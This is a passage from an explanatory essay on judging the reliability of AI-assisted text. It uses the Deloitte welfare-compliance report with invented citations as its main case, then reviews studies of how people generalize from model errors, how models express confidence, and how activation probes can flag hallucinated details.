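The most serious invention was a quotation from the judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case about "robodebt", an earlier government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025) reports that Deloitte attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders, which have no such paragraphs, and misspelled the judge's name. Three times, Deloitte gave a case number that belongs to an unrelated migration case. It also treated *Amato* as a decided case, although the parties had settled it with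 orders they agreed to.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to complete their draft citations in the right style from a source list they supplied. Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the in-house tool's output and corrected some of the errors, but not all.

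DEWR's staff had looked at the footnotes too. On 1 July, three days before the date on the final report, they sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues", nine of them about broken links. But the references to invented books and articles had no links, so checking links couldn't expose them.

### What the outside reader recognised

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the first error. He told the Associated Press (2025) that he had never heard of the book attributed to Burton Crawford, a professor at the same university, and that its title sounded preposterous for someone in her field. The title suits a report on welfare compliance, so most readers would have had no reason to question it, but Rudge knew her work and the literature on welfare law. "I would've studied that book if it existed", he told the Australian Financial Review (*How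 One Academic Unraveled Deloitte's AI Errors*, 2025).

Graell (2025), in *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government*, describes how Rudge asked some of his colleagues about their supposed works, then went back to the report. He eventually found up to 20 errors and alerted the press.

Like the scientist who saw a garbled version of their own name, Rudge recognised a detail that had little to do with the argument. Luck played a part in both cases. A welfare lawyer might have missed the invented works if the first ones had all been attributed to software engineers in Sweden, as one in the report was. The scientists then needed a checklist to prompt them to check the references again, whereas one strange title was enough for Rudge.

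Finding the false references didn't require an expert. After the story broke, DEWR's staff checked the references one by one and marked 46 of the final report's 140 entries "review required". Many of the faults were minor, such as a misspelled name or an outdated edition, but in about 20 cases the staff couldn't find the cited work or concluded that it didn't exist. Someone who checked ten random entries before publication would have had about an 80% chance of finding at least one of those 20.

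The faults were also unevenly spread. The staff marked eight of the 14 entries on pages 52 to 58 for review, and four of the 26 on pages 89 to 94. Part of the difference is repetition, since the nonexistent book and a speech that the staff couldn't trace each appear twice in the earlier pages. A reader who checked only the last few pages of references could have been fairly reassured.

Even this systematic check was inconsistent. Deloitte had cited an Ombudsman's report five times as "No 3 of 2017", when it was No 2. The staff marked three of these entries for review and two as accurate. In separate documents, they also accepted citations that attributed the same article by the legal scholar Terry Carney to two different journals.

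### What the department said about the substance

On 22 August, the day the first press query arrived, Deloitte assured DEWR in writing that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later, a journalist asked about the invented quotation. Deloitte later acknowledged that the main text also contained errors, in its summary of the *Amato* case.

In a letter of 8 September, released by DEWR (2025), a deputy secretary warned Deloitte that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of its analysis and recommendations. She also complained that Deloitte hadn't told the department that AI had caused them, and asked it to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

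The department was more reassuring in public. When it posted a corrected version on 3 October, it said that the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. Deloitte made the same claim in the new version, based on its own review, which its chief risk officer directed.

Deloitte paid the refund, about 22% of the contract's value. In a letter of 14 October, Deloitte's chief executive apologised and accepted that staff had not followed appropriate review processes (Deloitte, 2025). By December, the partner responsible was leaving the firm, according to an Australian Financial Review article reproduced in amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The department replaced the corrected report with another corrected version on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (DEWR, 2025).

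### From one false reference to the rest

Whether one error casts doubt on the rest of a text depends on what the other parts have in common with it. The BVI answer got the acronym's meaning wrong and based its explanation on that meaning, so a reader who found the mistake had good reason to reject the explanation too. But a sentence about a computer fault may still be true when the book cited in its footnote doesn't exist, if the sentence is based on an inspection of the code.

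Readers had good reason to doubt the other references in Deloitte's report, because the same tools had completed them in the same step. About one in seven turned out to be untraceable. The same doubt was justified for the *Amato* summary, which staff had shortened with AI at the same late stage. It is less clear whether it should extend to the findings about the computer system.

When a human author cites a book that doesn't exist, most readers would doubt the rest of the work too. The author has either made the book up or copied the reference without checking it, and that kind of dishonesty or carelessness could affect any page. Janina Boughey, a legal scholar whose work Deloitte offered as a replacement source, told the Australian Financial Review that she would "almost certainly" refer a student's paper with such errors for an integrity check. Wrong quotations are common in medical papers,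 and readers don't usually discard a paper because of one, but in those cases the cited source at least exists.

A false reference is weaker evidence about the rest of a work when the writer is a model than when the writer is a person. A model can invent a reference without intending to deceive, and it can get a hard task right while citing its sources badly, as GPT-6 Astra did in some of its First Proof solutions.

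Deloitte's defence depends on this separation. It says that its staff did the analysis and that AI damaged only the references and one case summary. Readers can test this explanation by checking whether the team's source list contains a real work behind each false reference, and whether that work supports the sentence it was cited for.

Carney's 2024 article exists, and Deloitte gave the correct journal, volume and year but the wrong title. Critics objected that Carney argues against the kind of system Deloitte cited the article to support, but Deloitte disputed this.

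Deloitte replaced Burton Crawford's supposed book with a chapter she had written with two other scholars, including Boughey. Boughey reviewed the replacements that included her own work and said they didn't support one of Deloitte's statements and might support two others only in a general way. Burton Crawford agreed, and was not convinced that Deloitte had "simply cited the wrong publications". Rudge told The Guardian that the corrected report sometimes replaced one false reference with five or more new ones, which suggested to him that the original claim hadn't come from any particular source. Deloitte might have added extra sources out of caution, but that wouldn't explain why some of them didn't support its statements.

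The evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt the report's legal and theoretical arguments, where most of the invented works appeared, but much less reason to doubt the findings that Deloitte based on interviews, internal documents and code. Rudge hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate, because its conclusions agreed with other widespread evidence. That agreement supports the conclusions but doesn't make the report more reliable, since a reader who accepts them for this reason is relying on the other evidence.

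A false reference in a published report is still a reason to doubt every section, whether a person or a language model wrote it. The people responsible for checking the reference missed something basic, and they were usually responsible for the other sections too.

Suppose a report has ten sections, and a reader thinks it 80% likely that someone reviewed it carefully. Each section has a 2% chance of a serious error if the review was careful and a 20% chance otherwise. Before the reader checks anything, the chance of an error in any one section is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 5.6%. If the reader finds an error in the first section, the probability that the review was careless rises from 20% to 0.04 / 0.056, or about 71%. The chance of an error in each other section rises to about 15%, and the chance that at least one of the other nine contains an error rises from 31% to 67%.

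In this example, both answers are partly right. Any particular section is still probably sound, so discarding the report would waste a lot of good work. But the report probably contains another serious error, so a reader shouldn't rely on an important section without checking it. The figures assume that the same people reviewed every section with the same care. If one team had checked the references and another the code, an error in the references would be only weak evidence of errors in the code.

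The errors led the Department of Finance to question Deloitte's other work. It asked the firm how it knew that similar errors didn't "remain undetected elsewhere", and it asked every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year about the quality of the firm's work. The concern was reasonable because staff on other projects could use the same in-house AI tool. In November, Fortune (2025) reported fabricated research in a Deloitte report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

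A later case shows that false references and errors of substance can occur together. In October, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Western Australia wanted a refund for an AI-assisted Deloitte report on universities. The Deloitte report contained both fake references and wrong sums. Such cases can't show how often the two occur together, because a report with one false reference and no other faults would be much less likely to make the news.

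## Guessing from one answer how a model will do on the next

A reader who finds an error in a report has to guess whether the unchecked parts are reliable. Users of a model often make similar guesses from good answers. A shop owner, for example, might try a model on ten customer emails, like the replies, and let it answer the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make such guesses.

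### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues call the rule that people follow the human generalization function and write it as b(x | x′, f). Here f is the model, x′ is a question whose answer the person has seen, and x is a question whose answer the person hasn't seen. The value of b, from 0 to 1, is the person's estimate of the chance that the model will get x right. Before seeing any answer, the person has an earlier estimate, b(x | f). The change in belief is

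Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

If someone gives a model a 60% chance of solving a physics problem, then raises that estimate to 75% after watching it solve a different one, the change in their estimate, Δ, is 0.15.

Vafa and colleagues collected these beliefs through an online survey. Its questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then revised their estimate or kept it. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the survey collected 18,972 judgements. It didn't name any model, so participants couldn't rely on a product's reputation.

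For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. So Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and in later rounds they mostly used pairs it predicted would do so. On 492 new pairs, BERT ranked a pair that had changed people's beliefs above one that hadn't 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's inferences are therefore regular enough for a program to learn.

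A wrong answer is more likely than a right one to change what people expect of a model. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average chance of a change in belief of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the questions also seems to matter. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not affect people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would be more likely to. One participant explained a change in belief by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". Vafa and colleagues warn that such patterns don't hold for every pair.

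These inferences would make sense if the answers came from a person. In a smaller survey, Vafa and colleagues told participants that the answers came from people or AI systems, but not which was which. Participants therefore had to treat both alike, but their predictions were better calibrated for people. When they were confident the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a person had given it. The survey covered only high school chemistry and one kind of logic puzzle, and only 15 people supplied the human answers.

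The questions in these surveys were unrelated tasks. Passages of one document can have more in common, as Deloitte's references did, so one passage may reveal more about another.

### Better on every question, worse in use

Vafa and colleagues show that a better model can give worse results if it leads people to misjudge which tasks it can do. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. The better model can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

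Suppose an office has 100 questions of each kind. Its staff see the simpler model fail at calculus, so they use it only for arithmetic and get 100 right answers. They see the more capable model solve a few multivariable problems, assume it can do all the mathematics, and give it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong.

Which result is better depends on how bad a mistake is. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses c, the simpler model earns 100 and the more capable one earns 200 − 100c, which is more only if c is below 1. If c is 3, the more capable model loses 100. Staff who knew about the gap would give the more capable model only the 200 questions it can answer and earn 200, whatever the value of c. The same is true in Gans's model of hidden weak spots.

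To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well their results matched people's expectations. They added b to a model's score for each question it got right and α(1 − b) for each one it got wrong, then scaled the total to between 0 and 1. The weight α represents how serious mistakes are. For a given α, a user relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The table shows four of the models.

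| Model | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 90% | User needs 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when the penalty for mistakes was small and worst when it was very large. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

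The reversal appears in the table but is very small. When α is 99, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about those questions. That doubt was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The scores also depend on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on beliefs that BERT estimated, and nobody in the study actually put a model to use. A more secure finding is that people would have given each of the eight models just over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong, so the failures of the much more capable models were no easier to foresee.

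### Difficulty concordance

People who see a student solve a hard equation expect the same student to manage an easy one. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether that expectation holds for language models. They gave 32 models from 2020 to 2023 five kinds of task: adding numbers, unscrambling words, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and rearranging information such as a conference schedule. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on what percentage of ordinary people others would expect to get it wrong.

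Difficulty concordance measures how closely a model's results fit a pattern in which it gets every question right up to some level of difficulty and every harder question wrong. If a model has perfect concordance, a user only needs to learn that level to predict which questions it will get right.

Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. One gets the 50 easiest right and the 50 hardest wrong. The other gets 40 of the easiest 50 right and 10 of the hardest 50. Both do worse on harder questions, but only the first has a range of difficulty where the user can stop checking its answers.

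The real models were more like the second. Their accuracy fell on almost every task as questions got harder for people, so human difficulty was a useful guide to where errors were likely. But they also failed on very simple questions. None of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. It made little clear progress on easy ones except in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

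A range of questions could still be safe if people caught the model's errors there. To test this, Zhou and colleagues asked participants to judge whether outputs were correct, incorrect or avoided the question, or to say they were unsure. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams came close to being safe, because anyone can check them quickly. On harder questions, participants recognised the difficulty but still often accepted wrong answers, and they didn't become more sceptical as the model became less accurate.

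Early models often avoided questions, but GPT-4 almost never did. Suppose an older model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and avoids the other 50. A newer one gets 60 right and 38 wrong, and avoids two. The newer model gives twice as many right answers but also almost twice as many wrong ones, and the user can no longer see which questions were too hard for it. A careful person would avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, but the models did not.

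Many of the older models' non-answers were irrelevant text rather than admissions of ignorance, so giving more of them didn't make those models more honest. Zhou and colleagues suggest that non-answers fell because developers trained models to look helpful and penalised answers that seemed evasive. Developers can also encourage non-answers, as Anthropic's Siege showed in First Proof.

### Later tests on reasoning models

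Zhou and colleagues did not test any reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In a later collection of examples, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues report the same problems in OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a larger Llama model. They describe the examples as anecdotal, so the collection shows that the failures occurred but not how often.

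Researchers at Google DeepMind studied the question more systematically in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025). Even the best reasoning models of the time consistently failed at easy tasks such as counting and travel planning, partly because they took statistical shortcuts and had trouble with long texts. The researchers also rewrote well-known puzzles to make them trivial, much as a river-crossing puzzle becomes trivial if the boat can carry everyone at once. Models did not necessarily do better on the easier versions.

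*Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares models with people on exam problems. The models were right 86% of the time on problems that only 18% of people solved, but only 29% of the time on some that 46% of people solved. Only the first difference was statistically significant, so the test shows that models can do well where people do badly, but the failures on easier problems could be due to chance.

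How hard people find a problem may be becoming a less useful guide to whether a model will get it wrong. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that difficulty for people and difficulty for models diverge as models get better at reasoning. With more reasoning, the length of a model's working depended increasingly on how hard people find the problem, rather than on how likely the model was to get it wrong. A user who treats long working as a warning sign would therefore often check answers that didn't need checking.

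In some fields, though, models make errors where a person would expect them. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports nearly perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Most of the remaining errors were on questions that needed probability calculations or involved changing scientific knowledge. On the hardest questions, different models gave the same wrong answers.

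*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) also reports that 142 people and 46 models made similar errors on everyday reasoning. But the match was weaker for the strongest models, such as GPT-5.2, which scored 87% against the human average of 71%. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) seems to point the other way. On abstract visual puzzles, its classifiers distinguished weaker models' errors from people's more easily than they did stronger models' errors. Both findings can be true, because the first is about which questions go wrong and the second is about what the wrong answers look like. If stronger models do get different questions wrong from people, but give wrong answers that look more human, readers will find their errors harder both to predict and to recognise.

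### Bidding for a tool after watching it fail

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured whether people stop using a model after seeing it fail, which neither Vafa's nor Zhou's group did. They tested this with a tool that turns written instructions into diagrams. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 577 American adults.

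In the first phase, each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a simple chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. The researchers controlled the results so that the tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easier to notice, and then saw a summary of the results.

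In the second phase, participants could pay to use the tool on new diagrams, writing their own instructions. They won $0.50 if the tool produced the right diagram. For each diagram, they stated the most they would pay, and the computer then drew a random price. If the random price was no higher than their bid, they paid that price and used the tool. Otherwise, they kept their money. This makes it sensible to bid what the chance to use the tool is worth. A participant who cares only about average winnings and expects a 60% chance of success should bid $0.30.

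The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21 after one, three and five errors, so more errors reduced reliance, as the researchers had expected. Treated as estimates of success, these bids correspond to chances of 54%, 48% and 42%, although participants had watched the tool succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The observed success rate fell by 40 percentage points, while the estimate implied by the bids fell by only 12. Participants may have bid low because they disliked risk or doubted their own instructions, but these reasons would have applied similarly in all three groups.

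Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on easy diagrams to do more damage than errors on hard ones, because easy errors would make a tool seem less predictable. The average bids were $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. The type of error also didn't matter more when there were several errors.

This null result doesn't establish that people are indifferent to mistakes on easy tasks. The experiment was large enough to probably detect a difference of about $0.05, but the true difference could plausibly be around $0.03, which is about how much two extra errors lowered bids. In a survey before and after the experiment, errors on easy tasks reduced people's expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard tasks. Participants may have thought less of the tool without bidding much less for it.

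### Projecting human difficulty onto a model

Other experiments have found that people lower their expectations of a model more when it fails an easy task than when it fails a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, attribute this to human projection, the belief that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI.

Their account has two parts. The first is that people judge others by a single level of ability. Suppose a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. A strong pupil solves 99% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. After seeing one answer, a teacher should update their beliefs about the pupil as follows.

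| What the teacher sees | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Easy problem right | 55% |
| Hard problem right | 78% |
| Hard problem wrong | 27% |
| Easy problem wrong | 5% |

A success on a hard problem is good evidence of ability, and a failure on an easy one is strong evidence against it. In the second part of the account, people apply this reasoning to AI, judging a problem's difficulty by how hard it is for humans. Reasoning from a single ability works well for pupils, but people wrongly assume that the same problems are hard for humans and AI.

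Dreyfuss and Raux compared people's predictions of ChatGPT's performance with its actual results on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so knowing how hard a problem was for people did not help to predict its result. Yet participants overestimated its chance of solving the easiest problems, putting it at about 90%, and underestimated its chance on the hardest, putting it at 65%.

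Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy usually fell as tasks became harder for humans. The tasks may explain the difference. Theirs included additions of up to 100 digits and scrambled words of up to 20 letters, which are hard for any system, while the school problems covered a narrower range. Projection is therefore sometimes roughly right about the trend, but it fails when people assume that a model will reliably answer easy questions.

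Dreyfuss and Raux also showed participants one of ChatGPT's answers and measured how much it changed their expectations of how ChatGPT would do on another, hard problem. Their estimates imply that a failure on an easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, and that a success on a hard problem raised expectations by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one.

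These figures help explain why Anthis and colleagues found so little. A 5-point difference in the chance of winning $0.50 is worth only about $0.025, half of what their experiment could reliably detect. Their participants also saw all ten diagrams, so anyone who watched the tool fail on simple diagrams also watched it succeed on complex ones. Based on Dreyfuss and Raux's figures, those successes could have offset the failures, whereas a user who sees only one silly mistake has seen no successes to offset it.

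A field experiment with a parenting chatbot shows the consequences such a mistake can have. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from the chatbot, followed by two useless ones. For half of the participants, the useless answers were misunderstandings that a reasonable person might have. For example, when asked which car seat to buy, the chatbot might explain where to install one. For the other half, the answers were just as useless but much stranger, such as advice on brands of baby food.

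The strange answers reduced people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the people who had seen the strange answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Most of the chatbot's answers were useful, and its strange mistakes were a poor guide to the rest, because it selected answers using a measure of similarity that differs from a person's.

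In a laboratory experiment described in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people projected their own choices onto AI about as much as onto other people. Their predictions of other people were substantially more accurate, so projection can work well for predicting what a colleague will do but badly for predicting what a model will do.

### Whether practice corrects the guess

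If projection comes from inexperience, people should do it less as they see more of a model's results. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by giving participants 60 mathematics problems to assign to either a person or an AI system. Half were grade-school problems, marked with a blue border, that people solved 78% of the time. The other half were high-school problems, marked with a green border, that people solved 23% of the time. The AI system solved both kinds 66% of the time. After each choice, participants saw whether the answer was right. At the end, they chose who should solve ten more problems of each colour.

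The best choice was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI system, for an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20. Giving every problem to the AI system would average 13.2. After 60 rounds of practice, when the system had a name, "Morgan", and typed its example answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants made the best choice and 34% gave it every problem. When the researchers presented the same system as a "black box" with no human features, 73% made the best choice and 15% gave it every problem.

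Many participants had therefore learned the pattern, but a large minority hadn't, and a humanlike presentation made learning harder. Each version had fewer than 60 participants, so the percentages are imprecise. In an earlier and larger sample, the black box also led fewer people to give the system everything, but it didn't lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux made the levels clearer in the second sample because they think participants in the earlier one had misjudged which problems were hard for people.

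Projection may not explain every bad choice either. A participant who gave half of the 30 blue problems to people and half to the AI system would, by chance, see the system do at least as well as people about 30% of the time. Even someone with no preconceptions could then conclude that the system was good enough at both kinds of problem. But chance can't easily explain the difference between the two presentations, because the success rates were the same in each.

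More practice might not help someone who projects completely. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, such a person never settles on using AI for only the easy problems or only the hard ones. If AI does better than people on hard problems, the person concludes that it has more ability and must also be better at easy ones. If it does worse, the person stops using it altogether. Learning then stalls, as it can in Gans's model.

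An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), likewise reports that people expected an AI system's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

The experiment by Anthis and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that experience helps. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. Participants who followed AI moderately or often showed no such difference. After five easy errors, people who rarely followed AI bid $0.09 less than those who often did. People who follow AI may have learned that it can fail at simple things, but they may also just like it more. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

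People can be taught where a model fails instead of having to learn it from experience. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined why an earlier attempt by Mozannar and colleagues (2023) had not made people more accurate when they answered questions with a model's help. One reason was that accuracy was the wrong measure of whether the teaching had worked, since a person may learn that a model is bad at a certain kind of problem and still be unable to solve it alone. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people to predict whether the model would succeed, and found that teaching improved those predictions.

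Teaching people a model's weaknesses also requires error patterns that are worth learning. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required, then looked for skills that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A GPT-4o user has less to remember, but someone who knew that one weakness perfectly would still miss almost nine in ten of the model's errors. Finer categories might reveal more patterns, but people would then have more to learn. Automatic methods for finding the known patterns had mixed success.

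Anthis and colleagues suggest that people need a clear pattern rather than a human one. Few people are troubled that a calculator can multiply large numbers but can't hold a conversation, because they know exactly what it does. Anthis and colleagues made the pattern clear in their experiment by ordering the diagrams, and Dreyfuss and Raux put a coloured border around each problem. A long report has no such borders, so its readers would have to work out what kind of passage they were looking at before they could apply anything they had learned. They also rarely find out whether an unchecked passage was right.

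## Marking the doubtful passages for the reader

In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, coloured borders showed participants what kind of problem they were looking at. Software could mark the doubtful passages of a long text in a similar way, to replace the hesitation that would warn a listener in conversation. It would need some measure of which passages are likely to be wrong.

### Putting the model's confidence into words

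A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. These probabilities carry some information about whether an answer is right, but users normally see only the finished text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information users miss. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

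For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the confidence of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 by the probabilities the models gave to the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they had GPT-4o mini answer and then assess whether its answer was true, and they used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. 122 people read the questions with the models' answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

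A model that gets 75% of questions right and reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, using the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

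The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while users' confidence in the answers scored 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, users also overestimated the models' accuracy. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic weren't detectably better at judging the answers.

In a second set of experiments, with 179 other people, the answers came with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. Each answer had a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Participants were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident and when its explanation was longer. Long explanations did not make wrong answers easier to recognise, as the AUC across the three models was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

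Steyvers and colleagues then used the same data to simulate a system whose wording matches its confidence. They kept a participant's estimate only if the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, users' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones than with the models' ordinary explanations. No participant used a system that consistently worked this way, and regular users might learn to rely on its hedges or stop noticing them.

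Matched wording didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know the right one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning is therefore most useful to readers who can look up the answer.

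Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound more confident than their probabilities justify. Developers train models on answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has already written an answer may also tend to continue with text that supports it.

A number can be harder to interpret than a phrase. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the response was correct, others the share of the response that was accurate. A council that saw "90%" on the water report could conclude that the whole report was probably right or that about a tenth of it was wrong. One interviewee assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified".

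Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, in which labels showing confidence or sources had small effects on how people perceived the chatbot. The effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever the label.

### Reading the model's activations

A statement of confidence at the start of an answer doesn't show which parts are doubtful. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built detectors that score every token as the model writes it. They focused on invented names, dates, citations and similar details, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

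A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small program that learns to estimate some property of the text from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result, p, is the estimated chance that the token belongs to an invented detail. Obeso and colleagues attached their probes about 95% of the way through the model's layers. A linear probe requires almost no extra computation because the model produces the activations anyway.

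A probe learns its weights from labeled examples. To get these, Obeso and colleagues asked models for long answers with as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates and other details and searched the web for evidence of each. A detail counted as hallucinated if Claude found it unsupported or couldn't find enough information to decide.

A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 of these labels. In a test on passages with 904 planted errors, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors but also wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Since the researchers used such labels both to train the probes and to grade them, the probes' measured accuracy is uncertain.

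Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with sampling-based checking, which means putting the same question to a model repeatedly and flagging whatever varies between the answers. One version, semantic entropy, first groups the answers by meaning, so that differences in wording alone don't count.

The table shows the percentage of errors each method caught for Llama 3.3 70B, at a setting where the method wrongly flagged 10% of correct items. The adapted probe also makes small adjustments to the model itself.

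| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | AUC 0.71, 39% caught | AUC 0.87, 65% caught | AUC 0.90, 72% caught |
| Long medical answers | AUC 0.60, 26% caught | AUC 0.87, 65% caught | AUC 0.91, 71% caught |
| Short trivia answers | AUC 0.81, 55% caught | AUC 0.95, 86% caught | AUC 0.98, 95% caught |
| Mathematics problems | AUC 0.79, 40% caught | AUC 0.86, 69% caught | AUC 0.88, 65% caught |

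The advantage was largest on long answers, for which Obeso and colleagues had to adapt semantic entropy. But on mathematics problems answered by a smaller Llama model, semantic entropy scored 0.85, about the same as the linear probe. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones.

The probes also worked on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues trained adapted probes on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested each on the other models' answers. The AUC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the probe's own model. Readers can therefore check text from a model whose activations are secret by running it through an open model with a probe attached. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because some of a large model's correct statements rely on facts a small model hasn't retained,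 which makes those statements hard to tell from inventions. So a probe on an open model may be least reliable on text from the strongest models.

The mathematics result is surprising because the training labels marked invented details rather than faulty reasoning. Obeso and colleagues scored each whole solution by its highest-scoring token. The probes could therefore help separate wrong solutions from right ones, but the test didn't measure whether they marked the faulty step. A probe also gives only a probability, unlike a formal proof checker.

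These probes look for invented details, such as the nonexistent book on welfare law that Deloitte cited, but many false statements contain none. For example, a report might credit a real book to a real author who didn't write it. Obeso and colleagues name such errors as the main limit of their approach. A probe also can't mark an omission, because there is no token to score.

A system could use the scores to withhold doubtful answers instead of marking them. When Obeso and colleagues tried this on short factual questions, they had to withhold about half of the correct answers to reduce errors meaningfully. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a similar scenario, in which lowering the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers, even with well-calibrated confidence scores. Marking passages is less wasteful, because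 a reader who checks a correct claim loses only some time.

### What two unmarked errors cost

Suppose a report makes 200 claims, ten of them false, and a detector flags 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. It flags about 18 claims, of which eight are false and about ten are true. The other two false claims remain among the roughly 182 unflagged ones.

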